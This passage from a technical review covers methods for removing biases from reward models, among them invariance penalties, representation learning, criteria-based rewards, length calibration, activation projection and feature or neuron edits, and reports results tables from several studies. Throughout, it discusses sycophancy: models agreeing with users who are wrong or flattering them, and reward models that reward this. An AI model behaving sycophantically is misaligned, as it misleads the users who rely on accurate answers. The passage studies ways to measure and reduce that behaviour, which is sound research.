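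Correcting two biases at once also weakened the result. When the sentence appeared in 40% of pairs, mostly in the winning response, penalizing sycophancy alone raised accuracy on the altered test pairs from 82.6% to 88.6%. When length was penalized too, accuracy rose only to 84.4%. This drop was much smaller when the sentence appeared in 80% of pairs.

#### Requiring the same scores with and without the feature

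Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Reward Hacking*, start from counterfactual invariance, the requirement that a response's score stay the same if only an irrelevant feature changes. Checking this directly would require a counterfactual version of every response, so they enforce a weaker condition that they can test on ordinary data. The reward model's outputs must have the same distribution for responses with and without the feature. They penalize the maximum mean discrepancy, a measure of how far apart two distributions are. For length, they sort responses into bins and compare every pair of bins.

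The weaker condition can hold in a reward model that is still biased. Suppose most users are right, so responses that agree with them should score one point higher on average. To make the score distributions for agreeing and non-agreeing responses match, the reward model has to subtract that point from the agreeing ones. A response that agrees with the user would then score one point lower than an equally accurate response that doesn't.

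A conditional version of the penalty reduces this problem by comparing chosen responses only with other chosen responses, and rejected ones only with other rejected ones. Agreeing responses can then score higher overall if raters choose them more often. Fein and colleagues set a similar target for length, which should not affect the scores of equally correct answers. However, the conditional penalty depends on raters choosing well. If they choose some poor responses because those responses are agreeable, the penalty will raise the scores of those responses to match the rest of the chosen group.

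Wang and colleagues tested for sycophancy using questions in which the user tentatively suggests an answer. They added "Yes, you are right." to the chosen response 80% of the time and to the rejected response otherwise. They then trained policies with each reward model and sampled 50 responses to each test prompt. The percentage of prompts with sycophantic responses was 92.7% with an ordinary reward model, 62.6% with the unconditional penalty and 19.8% with the conditional one.

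The drop is large, but the user's suggestion in these prompts was always *correct*. A response that said "Yes, you are right." and gave the suggested answer was therefore true, so pleasing the user never conflicted with being accurate. The experiment shows that the penalty can stop a policy from habitually using a phrase, but it does not measure regressive agreement, where the policy agrees with a user who is wrong.

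The method also had mixed effects on accuracy. In a separate experiment, the researchers linked positive reviews to a particular topic, then trained models to classify reviews as positive or negative. On Yelp reviews that mentioned the topics, the conditional penalty raised average accuracy from about 70% to 99%. On IMDB film reviews, it lowered accuracy from 74% to 58%, while the unconditional penalty raised it to 88%. A developer therefore needs to test both versions on their own task.

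#### Learning a representation without the bias

*Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees* (Ng, Blöbaum and colleagues, 2025) describes CARD, a method that separates the bias from the rest of the text before training the reward model. In the first stage, an encoder compresses each prompt and response into two groups of hidden variables, one of which must be statistically independent of the bias label. A decoder must reconstruct the text from both groups together, which discourages the encoder from discarding information. In the second stage, the reward model learns only from the independent group.

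The researchers prove that, under certain assumptions, this procedure recovers all the information that is independent of the label and nothing else. The main assumption is that changing the label noticeably changes the distribution of the biased variables. They also use differences between raters to prove a result for unlabelled biases. If every rater responds to all the legitimate qualities of an answer, and no irrelevant feature influences every rater, then the qualities that influence all of them are the legitimate ones.

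That second result would not help with a form of sycophancy that all raters like. The researchers acknowledge that a spurious feature every rater responds to would look the same as a real sign of quality. Their experiments cover only labelled biases, so the result for unlabelled ones remains theoretical.

Their sycophancy test is better designed than the one by Wang and colleagues, because it includes users who suggest wrong answers. In training, "Yes, you are right." mostly appeared in correct responses to users who were right. The researchers then varied how often this pattern held in the test data and recorded each method's lowest accuracy:

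| Method | Lowest accuracy |
|---|---|
| CARD | 63% |
| Conditional or unconditional invariance penalty (Wang and colleagues' method) | 54% |
| Random scores | 49% |
| Ordinary reward model | 47% |

CARD did best, but 63% is not far above guessing, and the models were small and built on BERT, a language model from 2018. CARD stayed within 5 points of a model trained without the added sentence, so that model must have been weak too. The experiment supports the idea behind the method, but it is weaker evidence that the method would work for a modern reward model.

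#### What an added sentence leaves out

In all three studies, the researchers inserted a sentence to represent sycophancy, so they know exactly which responses contain the bias and how strongly it predicts the label. This also makes the problem much easier, because the labels contain no errors, the wording never changes, and removing the sentence leaves the answer intact. A naturally sycophantic response may adopt the user's wrong answer without any flattering phrase, or leave out a correction the user needed.

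Natural agreement is also harder to separate from accuracy. In CARD, the reward model can use only information that is independent of the bias label. If correct responses agree with the user more often than wrong ones, correctness is not independent of agreement, and CARD would treat correctness as part of the bias. DIR and the unconditional invariance penalty have the same problem. None of these experiments shows that a penalty can remove natural sycophancy while preserving the reward for agreeing with a user who is right.

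### Changing the form of the reward model

#### A separate head for length

An early way to isolate a bias was to give it a separate output in the reward model. ODIN, which Lichang Chen and colleagues introduced in 2024, uses two linear heads that take the same hidden representation as input. Training pushes information about length into one head and makes the other, the quality head, as uncorrelated with length as possible. The developer then discards the length head and trains the policy with the quality head.

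ODIN was designed for length, which can be measured exactly, whereas a sycophancy head would need a reliable label for every response. Li and colleagues also point out that methods like ODIN penalise only linear correlation, so the quality head could still depend on length in a nonlinear way.

#### A reward made of separate criteria

Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026), in *From Constitutions to Control*, replace the single learned score with a sum of named criteria:

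r = β₁s₁ + β₂s₂ + β₃s₃ + …

Each s is a language model's rating of the response on one criterion, such as accuracy or clarity, and each β is a weight. Because the criteria have names, a developer can see what the reward model favours and change it. Claude Opus 4.7 derived 329 criteria from Anthropic's published constitution for its Claude models. The researchers used 89 of them, mostly those whose ratings varied enough between responses to be informative.

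The researchers had a language model rank candidate responses using the constitution as a guide, then fitted the weights that best predicted its rankings. They repeated this with three open models: Gemma 3 12B, Qwen3 14B and GPT-OSS 20B. In each case, the same model rated the criteria and ranked the responses.

To test for sycophancy, the grader removes the user's opinion from the prompt, obtains a new response and checks whether the substance of the judgement has changed. The first version of this criterion looked for signs such as praise, but praising a good poem is not sycophantic if the model would have praised it without seeing the user's opinion.

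The constitution explicitly discourages sycophancy, but the reward model fitted to Gemma's rankings gave it a positive weight. Among responses that were equal on the other 88 criteria, Gemma tended to rank the more sycophantic ones higher. The weight was close to zero for Qwen and negative for GPT-OSS. Because the criteria overlap, a single weight can partly reflect related qualities that the grader measured badly, so the positive weight doesn't prove that Gemma favours sycophancy itself. Still, an ordinary reward model trained on the same rankings would have hidden the problem in its parameters.

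Gaebler and colleagues corrected the bias by replacing the fitted weight with a penalty. They used each reward model to select the best of a fixed set of responses to each prompt, then fine-tuned a policy on the selected responses. To test the policies, they had each one rate the same text twice on a five-point scale, once after the user claimed to like the text and once after the user claimed to dislike it. Stronger penalties reduced the difference between the two ratings in all three models. The policies had trained on feedback about poems and mathematical solutions, but the improvement extended to arguments, which the training had excluded.

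Some of the difference remained even with strong penalties, which the researchers attribute partly to grading errors. If the grader gives a sycophantic response a low sycophancy rating, a larger penalty makes that response *more* likely to be selected. Averaging several ratings would reduce these errors but cost more.

They also tried a more general safeguard, which prevents desirable behaviours from getting negative weights and undesirable ones from getting positive weights during fitting. For Gemma, this rules out a reward for sycophancy but doesn't guarantee a penalty, since the weight can be zero. The steering experiments gave similar results with this constraint. A developer who wants to reduce sycophancy that the policy already has would probably still need to set a negative weight by hand.

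#### Limiting what the reward model can learn

The form of a reward model can block a bias even without a change to its weights. In another experiment, Gaebler and colleagues altered preference labels to favour job recommendations that matched gender stereotypes. Policies trained with ordinary reward models learned this bias, and it spread to their film recommendations. With the criteria-based reward model, the share of stereotypical recommendations changed little as the labels became more biased.

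The rubric has a criterion for treating people differently because of their gender, but it does not record which gender benefits. The reward model therefore cannot directly reward stereotypes. It can still directly reward sycophancy, which has its own criterion and received a positive weight with Gemma.

A policy trained on a criteria-based reward could still exploit a behaviour that no criterion covers, and the wording of the criteria can introduce its own bias, as Bhattacharjee and colleagues found with rubrics for social harmony. The experiments selected from fixed sets of responses, so they didn't test the reward against a policy that can search for new ways to score highly.

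### Choosing a method

Counterfactual augmentation is the simplest option for a bias that is easy to describe and clearly too strong, provided the developer stops before the preference reverses. Removing sycophancy requires pairs that separate agreement from accuracy, or a criterion that compares responses with and without the user's opinion. CROME and RRM are more useful when the developer suspects several superficial biases but can't list them. All of these methods require preference comparisons or rankings and the ability to train a model, so the table lists only each method's additional requirements.

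| Method | Additional access | Main added cost | Must the bias be named? | Evidence on natural sycophancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual augmentation | A language model for rewriting | 500–1,000 examples per bias and a short fine-tuning run | Yes | Skew fell by 7.9 points and miscalibration rose by 3.8, both within sampling error |
| RRM | None | Training on extra comparisons | No | None in the comparisons with CROME |
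| CROME | A language model for rewriting | Rewrites across the training set and a full training run | No, but the qualities of a good answer must be | None in the main experiments |
| DIR | Hidden representations and a bias label for each pair | About a third more training time | Yes | None; tested with an added sentence |
| Causal invariance | Hidden representations and a bias label for each response | An extra penalty and tuning of its strength | Yes | None; tested with an added sentence and users who were always right |
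| CARD | Bias labels and a separate encoder | An additional training stage | Yes in the experiments, no in theory | None; tested with an added sentence on small models |
| ODIN | A numerical measure of the bias | A second output head | Yes | None; designed for length |
| Criteria-based reward | A language model for grading | Up to 89 ratings per response, plus fresh responses for some criteria | Yes, as one criterion among many | Ratings depended less on the user's opinion in all three models, but some effect remained |

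## Correcting a trained reward model without retraining

Many developers use a reward model that someone else trained and may lack the data or computing power to retrain it, but they can still correct it. Some corrections adjust the final score using a measurement of the response, such as its length. Others change the activations that produce the score, or the weights of the reward head. These corrections take few resources to try, and a developer can undo one that does harm.

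### Adjusting the score

The simplest correction is a length penalty:

corrected score = r − α × length

*Post-hoc Reward Calibration* (Huang, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) uses a common setting for α, 0.001 per character, as a baseline. This lowers a response's score by one point for every extra 1,000 characters. The effect of a one-point penalty depends on the reward model. On RewardBench 2, Fein and colleagues found that Skywork-Qwen-8B scored preferred responses 10.7 points above rejected ones on average, while the gap for the DeBERTa model was 0.005 points. The same penalty would hardly affect the first model's preferences but would far outweigh the second model's score differences. A penalty is also the wrong correction for the recent reward models that already score long answers too low.

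Huang and colleagues instead estimate the effect of length from the reward model's own scores. They assume that each score is the sum of a true reward and a bias that depends only on length. To estimate the bias, they plot scores against lengths and fit a smooth curve. At each length, the fit uses only responses of similar length and gives the closest ones the most weight. It then repeats the calculation with less weight on outliers. The corrected difference between two responses is:

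[r(A) − r(B)] − [curve at A's length − curve at B's length]

Suppose responses of 1,500 characters average 2.0 points and responses of 500 characters average 1.2. Response A has 1,500 characters and scores 2.3, while response B has 500 characters and scores 1.8, so A leads by 0.5 points. Subtracting the average score for each length leaves A with 0.3 and B with 0.6, so B leads by 0.3 after the correction.

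The curve needs no preference labels, and fitting it to 300,000 responses takes 30 seconds on one processor. It slopes downwards for a reward model that penalises length, so it can correct a bias in either direction. Across 33 reward models, the curve reduced the average absolute correlation between length and score on RewardBench from 0.29 to 0.02, while the fixed penalty only reduced it to 0.21. Applying the penalty and then the curve raised RewardBench scores by an average of 3.11 points, though four of the models got worse, by about a point at most. The same calculation works for other features that software can count. Correcting for headings, lists and bold text instead of length gave an average gain of 1.86 points.

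The method assumes that true quality does not vary with length on average. If longer answers in the data really are better, the curve includes that difference, and subtracting the curve removes reward that those answers deserved. The unconditional invariance penalty described earlier has the same weakness.

*Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida, 2026) tested both corrections on RM-Bench, which pairs correct and incorrect answers written in plain and elaborate styles. The correct answer has the more elaborate style in easy pairs and the plainer style in hard pairs. A reward model that ignored style would be equally accurate on both.

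| Correction | GRM, easy | GRM, hard | FsfairX, easy | FsfairX, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.7% | 45.7% | 88.4% | 49.8% |
| Length penalty | 84.0% | 51.3% | 82.4% | 59.6% |
| Fitted curve | 69.5% | 67.0% | 59.6% | 80.1% |

For GRM, a small reward model built on Gemma 2, the curve reduced the gap between easy and hard pairs from 41 points to less than 3. The curve overcorrected FsfairX, which had favoured elaborate answers and now favoured plain ones. Its overall accuracy stayed at 71.3%, so a developer who checked only that figure would not notice that the bias had reversed.

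One reason the curve can go wrong is that, like the style correlations described earlier, it pools responses to different prompts. If prompts that call for long answers also have higher scores, the curve will include that difference in the effect of length. Fein and colleagues fitted the curve for five reward models on responses to AlpacaEval, a set of general instructions. The correction reduced the average absolute correlation between length and score from 0.316 to 0.037 across all responses. But among responses to the same prompt, which are what best-of-N selection compares, the correlation rose slightly, from 0.10 to 0.12, and four of the five models now tended to give shorter answers higher scores.

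### Removing a direction from the activations

A developer with access to the activations can use a probe for the correction. Null-space projection subtracts from an activation its component along a chosen direction, so that a linear readout can no longer use it. Fein and colleagues apply it to the final hidden representation h, using a difference-of-means probe p of length 1:

h_null = h − α(p · h)p

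Here, α is the strength of the edit. A value of 1 removes the component completely, and 0.5 removes half of it.

The two-dimensional example used earlier to explain probes shows the effect. The probe is p = (0.6, 0.8), and the reward head, w = (1, 0), gives agreeing responses 3 points more on average. For the first response, h = (4, 5) and the probe reading is 6.4. Full projection therefore subtracts 6.4 × (0.6, 0.8) = (3.84, 5.12) and leaves (0.16, −0.12), which scores 0.16. The table gives the scores of all four responses at different strengths:

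| Response | h | Original score | α = 0.5 | α = 1 | α = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agrees | (4, 5) | 4 | 2.08 | 0.16 | −1.76 |
| Agrees | (6, 7) | 6 | 3.24 | 0.48 | −2.28 |
| Disagrees | (1, 2) | 1 | 0.34 | −0.32 | −0.98 |
| Disagrees | (3, 2) | 3 | 1.98 | 0.96 | −0.06 |
| Average bonus for agreeing | | 3 | 1.5 | 0 | −1.5 |

On the examples that define the probe, the average bonus is always 1 − α times its original size, so any strength α above 1 reverses the bias. This relationship is less exact on new responses.

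Projection also shrinks score differences that have nothing to do with agreement. The two agreeing responses were originally 2 points apart, and full projection leaves them only 0.32 apart. If the second response was better, most of the score difference reflecting that is gone too. Similarly, when Fein and colleagues removed directions for length, uncertainty and position together from Skywork-Qwen-8B, the average gap between its scores for preferred and rejected responses on RewardBench 2 fell from 10.7 to 5.5 points. Its accuracy hardly changed. But smaller score differences give the penalty for straying from the reference policy more weight in training, so a developer may need to adjust the penalty's strength after an edit.

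With a linear reward head, projecting the activation is the same as changing the head's weights:

w · h_null = [w − α(w · p)p] · h

In the example, full projection is equivalent to replacing the weights (1, 0) with (0.64, −0.48). A developer can save the new weights once and use the reward model as before, with no extra computation. To remove several directions, Fein and colleagues first make them perpendicular to one another so that the projection doesn't subtract any overlap between them more than once.

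### Length, expressed doubt and position

Fein and colleagues repeated their mathematics test for length after full projection. The table shows how often each reward model scored a correct solution above an incorrect one before and after the edit:

| Reward model | Concise, before | Concise, after | Padded, before | Padded, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5% | 45.8% | 83.7% | 46.6% |
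| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3% | 78.9% | 67.5% | 75.9% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9% | 84.5% | 71.0% | 81.4% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2% | 81.9% | 56.2% | 75.5% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2% | 75.3% | 67.7% | 69.8% |

The four newer models preferred shorter solutions, which made them less accurate when the correct solution was padded. The projection removed most of this bias in three of them and about a quarter of it in Skywork-Llama-8B. Their accuracy on concise solutions barely changed. The DeBERTa model preferred longer solutions. The projection removed almost all of that preference, and accuracy on padded solutions fell below 50%. The model had been picking the correct solutions because they were longer, and removing the bias couldn't give it the ability to recognize correct ones.

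The length edit lowered average accuracy on RewardBench 2 from 70.1% to 69.3%. Fein and colleagues conclude that the edit did no significant harm, but they would have concluded the same for any drop that was reliably smaller than 5 points. They chose that margin because it is about the spread between the top five models on the benchmark's leaderboard, so it is a lenient standard. The DeBERTa and AllenAI models lost the most, about 2 points each.

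A probe built from mathematics problems may not suit other subjects. On RewardBench 2, the edit reduced the DeBERTa model's correlation between length and score from 0.611 to 0.067, as intended, but raised AllenAI-Llama-8B's from 0.369 to 0.441. The researchers interpret this increase as the removal of an undue penalty on long responses, which fits the mathematics results. But the correlation would also rise if the model already favoured length on other kinds of prompt and the edit made that bias worse. Testing the model on counterfactual pairs from those other prompts would distinguish the two explanations.

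For best-of-N selection on AlpacaEval prompts, the researchers built new probes instead of reusing the one from mathematics. They sampled 64 responses to each of 293 prompts and built the probes by comparing the two longest with the two shortest. On 512 other prompts, the average absolute correlation between length and score within a prompt fell from 0.10 to 0.04. AlpacaEval uses a language model to judge responses and adjusts its verdicts for length. By this measure, the edited models' selections were rated better than the original ones for four of the five reward models. The exception was AllenAI-Llama-8B, whose original selections were rated better even though the edit had moved its correlation closer to zero.

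In a similar test on mathematics problems, the edit raised the average accuracy of the selected answers from 62.1% to 62.8%. The whole gain came from the DeBERTa model, which improved from 32.8% to 36.4%. The other four models had almost no length correlation within prompts before the edit, and their accuracy changed by at most 0.2 points.

#### Expressed doubt

Before correction, hedging a correct answer made the reward models 22.6 percentage points less likely, on average, to score it above an incorrect answer. After the projection, this penalty was within 4 points of zero for all five models.

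The edit also weakened the models' preference for direct answers when those answers were correct, a preference they should have kept. On mathematics questions it had ranked correctly, Skywork-Llama-8B favoured the direct version 100% of the time before the edit and 59.9% afterwards. The edited models still favoured direct answers more often on questions they had ranked correctly than on those they had got wrong, so some useful information survived. On the mathematics questions it had got wrong, Skywork-Llama-8B favoured the direct version 50.8% of the time after the edit.

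#### Position

A reward model with a position bias is more accurate when the correct option appears in some positions in a list than in others. Fein and colleagues moved the correct option from A through D and calculated the standard deviation of accuracy across the four positions. On mathematics questions, projection reduced the standard deviation from 27.7 to 4.3 points for the DeBERTa model. Newer models improved much less. For example, AllenAI-Llama-8B went from 10.8 to 7.9 points, and Skywork-Llama-8B did not improve.

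### How strong the edit should be

Full projection is not always the best choice. Fein and colleagues added the label "confidence: low", "medium" or "high" to answers and checked which version each reward model scored highest. Ideally, a model would favour high confidence on questions it can answer correctly and low confidence on the others. The table shows the correlation between the favoured label and whether the model ranked the correct answer first:

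| Reward model | No edit | α = 0.5 | α = 1 | α = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 0.18 | 0.33 | 0.39 | 0.01 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.15 | 0.00 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 0.27 | 0.33 | 0.10 | 0.06 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.13 | −0.01 |
| DeBERTa | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.04 |

Full projection doubled the correlation for the two Skywork-Qwen models but cut it by more than half for the two models built on Llama. The Llama-based models were initially better calibrated, so their response to the confidence labels probably contained more useful information. Removing half of the direction was safe for all five models. At 1.5 times full strength, projection reduced the correlation to nearly zero in every model that initially showed one.

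A developer therefore has to choose the correction strength separately for each reward model and each bias, using questions with known answers. The final result should come from different questions, because the best of several settings will look slightly better than it is on the questions used to choose it.

Fein and colleagues also tried projection on sycophancy, with much less success, for reasons the next section explains.

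### Penalising sycophancy with a probe

An earlier method adds a penalty for sycophancy instead of removing a direction. In *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy* (2024), Papadatos and Freedman use the output of their sycophancy probe, mentioned earlier, to lower the reward model's score:

corrected score = r − λ × (probe's sycophancy reading)

They found that optimising against the corrected score made several open language models less sycophantic.

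In the two-dimensional example, the penalty and the projection have the same effect on one reward head but not on the other. The probe reading is on average 5 points higher for agreeing responses than for disagreeing ones, so a penalty with λ = 0.6 lowers their relative score by 3 points. For the reward head used above, this cancels the bonus for agreement, as full projection does. The second reward head from the earlier example, (0.8, −0.6), gave no such bonus, and projection leaves it unchanged because w · p is zero. The penalty still takes 3 points from agreeing responses, which creates a bias against agreement.

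Using a probe to penalise sycophancy can be an advantage if the policy is already sycophantic and the developer wants to train that out, since a neutral reward model would not discourage it. But the penalty depends on the probe's accuracy, and a probe that detects all agreement would penalise honest agreement too.

### Switching off features and neurons

Projection at the final layer comes after the reward model has already combined the feature with everything else. Two other methods intervene earlier.

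#### Sparse-autoencoder features

Sun and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder to find features that respond to Markdown formatting. SteerRM, their correction, works as follows while the reward model reads a response:

1. At each selected layer, the autoencoder converts the activations into features.
2. The method sets the chosen formatting features to zero.
3. The autoencoder converts the remaining features back into activations, which replace the originals, and the reward model continues from there.

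The method uses existing autoencoders for Llama 3.1, the language model on which the reward models were built. They reproduced the reward model's activations well only in the first ten layers, so the researchers looked for features there. Most formatting features were in layers 1 to 3, and the method switches off the top ten features.

Across six reward models, SteerRM raised average accuracy on RM-Bench's hard pairs by 7.3 points, from 46.2% to 53.5%. Accuracy fell by 5.1 points on easy pairs, from 88.1% to 83.0%, and by 1.0 point on pairs with matching styles. Some loss on the easy pairs is expected, because formatting no longer favors the correct answer as strongly. The gap between easy and hard pairs shrank from 41.9 to 29.5 points, about 70% of its original size. Length, which SteerRM does not target, may account for part of the remaining gap.

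Even with no features switched off, passing a single layer's activations through the autoencoder changes the scores, because the reconstruction is imperfect. The average change was 0.65 to 1.14 points, depending on the layer. Subtracting only the unwanted features' contribution from the original activations would avoid this.

Sun and colleagues also applied the features they had found in a Skywork reward model to the other five models. For Tulu, accuracy rose from 33.9% to 62.3% on the hard pairs but fell from 91.9% to 54.2% on the easy ones, and overall accuracy dropped by 6.5 points. When the researchers selected features using Tulu itself, overall accuracy rose by 1.6 points. Models with the same base can contain the same features but use them differently, so a correction that works for one may damage another.

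The researchers argue that sparse features are essential because subtracting the average difference between formatted and plain activations ruined the models' accuracy. That result isn't evidence against null-space projection. The experiment subtracted the same vector from every response at several layers, whether or not the response had formatting, whereas projection subtracts an amount that depends on each response's probe reading. At the final layer, subtracting the same vector from every response would not change any ranking.

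SteerRM has no published test on sycophancy. The closest is a test on politeness. Adding polite phrases to the rejected responses reduced a Skywork model's accuracy from 65.5% to 61.0%, and SteerRM raised it to 66.0%. A polite phrase is much easier to isolate than agreement with a mistake because it can be recognized by its wording.

#### Neurons

Shinoda and colleagues intervene directly on a reward model's neurons, the individual units in its layers, so they need no autoencoder. They target five features: length, paragraph breaks, words shared with the prompt, exclamation marks and bold text. On 500 examples from RewardBench, they measure how strongly each neuron's activation correlates with each feature, and select the neurons with the highest and lowest correlations. When the reward model scores a new response, the method replaces these neurons' activations with their median values.

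The aim is to estimate what the scores would be if the two responses had the same superficial features. If the selected neurons carried all the information about length, fixing their values would prevent the reward model from distinguishing long responses from short ones. Setting the neurons to their medians worked better than setting them to zero.

An automated search chose about 21,500 neurons in GRM (1.7% of the total) and 1,900 in FsfairX (less than 0.1%).

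On RM-Bench, this method did much less harm on the easy pairs than the fitted length curve, but it also corrected much less. GRM's accuracy fell from 86.7% to 86.2% on the easy pairs and rose from 45.7% to 47.6% on the hard ones. FsfairX did the opposite, rising slightly from 88.4% to 89.0% on the easy pairs and falling from 49.8% to 49.0% on the hard ones. Shinoda and colleagues emphasise that their method avoids a trade-off between easy and hard pairs, but in these results that is mostly because the edited models behave almost like the originals.

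The results were somewhat better when the researchers used the edited reward models to label training data for two language models. Length-adjusted win rates on AlpacaEval rose by 0.4 to 4.4 points across all four combinations of language model and reward model. Three of the four also improved on TruthfulQA, a test of resistance to common misconceptions, but by one point at most. The length curve raised the adjusted win rate more than editing did in three of the four combinations, though it often lowered the unadjusted rate.

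### Choosing edits for each dataset

All of these methods require the developer to decide which bias to correct, as does HARVE, a 2026 method that edits the reward head. *BiasReducer*, published in September 2026 by a team that includes some of HARVE's developers, prepares edits for seven attributes in advance and chooses among them for each new dataset. The attributes are length, verbosity, formatting, emoji and exclamation marks, confidence, hedging and sycophancy.

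#### Learning the attributes

The method first trains the autoencoder described earlier, which reserves a feature for each attribute, to measure attributes from the reward model's activations. The autoencoder learns from the difference between the activations of the preferred and rejected responses in about 54,000 existing comparisons. Text measurements, such as word counts, determine what each feature tracks, and rewrites determine which direction counts as an increase. Another feature captures changes common to all rewrites, such as the polish a language model adds, so that the attribute features don't include them.

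Both kinds of supervision matter. Without the text measurements, the average correlation between a feature and its attribute fell from 0.55 to 0.17. Without the rewrites, the features moved in the right direction 75% of the time instead of 99%.

#### Preparing the edits

For each attribute, the method then calculates C, the covariance between the activations h and the attribute's feature, and edits the reward head:

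edited w = w − λ × [(w · C) / (C · C)] × C

This is the same operation as null-space projection, with C as the direction and λ as the strength. For an attribute that is either present or absent, C points in the same direction as a difference-of-means probe built from the same responses. The main difference is that Fein and colleagues used pairs written to isolate one feature, whereas C comes from ordinary responses, so it can include other qualities that tend to accompany the attribute.

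Replacing C with the direction the autoencoder uses to reconstruct an attribute reduced the average gains on the three test benchmarks from between 6.0 and 15.7 points to less than 1 point.

The method tries correction strengths λ from 0.125 to 2 and keeps the one that changes scores the most without lowering accuracy on about 13,000 held-out comparisons by more than 2 percentage points. This rule limits the damage to ordinary rankings, but it does not aim for zero bias. Any value above 1 reverses the attribute's estimated effect. In one case, the chosen strength for a length edit was 1.5, which by itself would turn a bonus for length into a penalty half as large. The rule may also stop the correction too early if the raters behind the held-out comparisons favoured an attribute for bad reasons, because removing it would then lower the measured accuracy.

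#### Selecting edits

For a new dataset, the method needs the responses, their activations and their original scores, but no preference labels. It ranks the attributes both by how strongly the scores vary with each attribute and by how much each edit would change the scores. It adds the two ranks and applies either the best edit or a combination of up to four, still within the 2-point limit. On JudgeBiasBench, a sample of 100 pairs led to the same first choice as the full dataset in 89% of trials.

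The researchers tested five reward models on three benchmarks and compared the edits with additional training based on RRM:

| Benchmark | Original | RRM-based training | Up to four edits | Gain from edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RM-Bench, hard pairs | 52.5% | 56.8% | 60.8% | 8.3 points |
| Arena-StyleConflict | 32.8% | 37.6% | 50.8% | 18.0 points |
| JudgeBiasBench | 67.0% | 71.6% | 73.9% | 6.9 points |

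These gains are large for a method that changes only one list of weights. On average, the edits beat the additional training on all three benchmarks, though the training did better on JudgeBiasBench for two of the five models.

The benchmarks also make overcorrection hard to see. In RM-Bench's hard pairs, the worse answer always has the more elaborate style. The Arena benchmark consists of 1,000 pairs in which people rejected a response that was at least 30% longer than the other and had at least as much formatting. A reward model that always chose the shorter response would score 100% on it. The 2-point limit provides some protection, but results on RM-Bench's easy pairs would show directly how much the edits reduce accuracy when the longer or better-formatted answer is right.

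The attribute names may also be imprecise. Applying only the sycophancy edit to one of the models, GRM-8B, raised its accuracy by 11.0 points on RM-Bench's hard pairs and 11.5 points on the Arena benchmark, though neither benchmark is about sycophancy. The direction labelled "sycophancy" therefore probably overlaps with length or formatting.

### Judged sycophancy after training

To see whether the edits also improve a policy, the researchers trained two small language models with the original and edited versions of RM-Mistral-7B. Claude Sonnet 5 then judged the policies' responses to 100 new prompts:

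| Policy | Quality (1–10) | Needlessly verbose | Sycophantic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, before training | 4.24 | 53% | 6% |
| Qwen3-4B, original reward model | 4.29 | 74% | 8% |
| Qwen3-4B, edited reward model | 4.53 | 58% | 4% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, before training | 3.85 | 66% | 6% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, original reward model | 4.02 | 70% | 11% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, edited reward model | 4.01 | 55% | 3% |

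Editing the reward model reduced sycophancy in both policies with no loss of quality, but the counts are small. Out of 100 prompts, sycophantic responses fell from 8 to 4 for Qwen and from 11 to 3 for Llama. The Qwen difference could easily be chance. The combined drop, from 19 to 7 out of 200, is unlikely to be chance, although this calculation ignores variation between training runs.

The judge gave each response a yes-or-no label for sycophancy. A response counted as sycophantic if it flattered the user without good reason or accepted a wrong or unsupported claim from the user. This definition rightly excludes honest agreement, but the judge had no answer key and had to decide which claims were wrong. A yes-or-no label also treats a needless compliment the same as endorsing a dangerous mistake.

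The test did not measure whether the policies still agreed with users who were right. A policy that had learned to contradict everyone would get a low sycophancy rate, and the problem might show up only in the general quality score. The prompts came from Chatbot Arena and were not designed to elicit agreement with a mistake, so the low rates are weak evidence of how the policies would behave on prompts that were. A stronger test would use questions with known answers and include both right and wrong suggestions from the user.

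It is also unclear which edit reduced the sycophancy. When the researchers applied only the sycophancy edit to RM-Mistral-7B, its accuracy fell by about a point on each of the three benchmarks. The improvement in the policies may have come partly from the edits for other attributes. For example, a policy that learns to write shorter answers has less room for compliments. Training a policy with each edit separately would show which ones reduce sycophancy. The researchers' best-of-N results can't show this because they cover only quality, verbosity and length.

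## Why a detected bias is often only partly removed

Null-space projection removed most of the length bias from three of the newer reward models and hardly changed their accuracy on concise answers. When Fein and colleagues applied the same edit to agreement with the user, it removed far less of the bias and made the models much less likely to accept a correct suggestion.

### Projecting out agreement

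The researchers used the sycophancy probe described earlier, which compares responses that give the user's suggested answer with responses that give a different one. They built it from 500 questions from each of three datasets and 1,172 from BigBench, a collection of varied reasoning tasks. The test used different questions from the same datasets.

They projected it out at full strength and repeated their two tests: how often a reward model sides with a wrong suggestion on questions it had answered correctly, and how often it accepts a correct one on questions it had answered wrongly. The table gives simple averages over the four datasets, so the starting rates differ slightly from the pooled ones given earlier:

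| Reward model | Sided with wrong suggestion, before | After | Accepted correct suggestion, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 67.3% | 64.4% | 43.5% | 29.0% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 45.6% | 34.8% | 47.3% | 25.6% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 25.8% | 18.3% | 43.6% | 25.7% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 51.9% | 50.1% | 81.8% | 28.0% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 29.3% | 24.5% | 39.2% | 26.5% |

After the edit, the models sided with wrong suggestions less often in 17 of the 20 combinations of model and dataset. The best results were on BigBench, where the rate for Skywork-Qwen-8B fell from 36.5% to 16.0%. The worst result was for AllenAI-Llama-8B on mathematics, where the rate rose from 75.6% to 88.7%. The models also accepted correct suggestions less often in 18 of the 20 combinations, and all five ended up accepting them at about the rate expected from guessing among four options.

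Fein and colleagues use such results to sort biases into two classes. Length, expressed doubt and position are low-complexity biases, which a linear direction captures well enough for a simple edit to work, though the researchers don't claim that these biases are strictly linear. Sycophancy and the preference for particular models' writing styles are high-complexity biases, which depend on context and overlap with real signs of quality. Because the classes depend on whether a simple linear edit can fix a bias, calling a bias high-complexity doesn't by itself explain why the edit failed.

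### How a bonus for agreement can help

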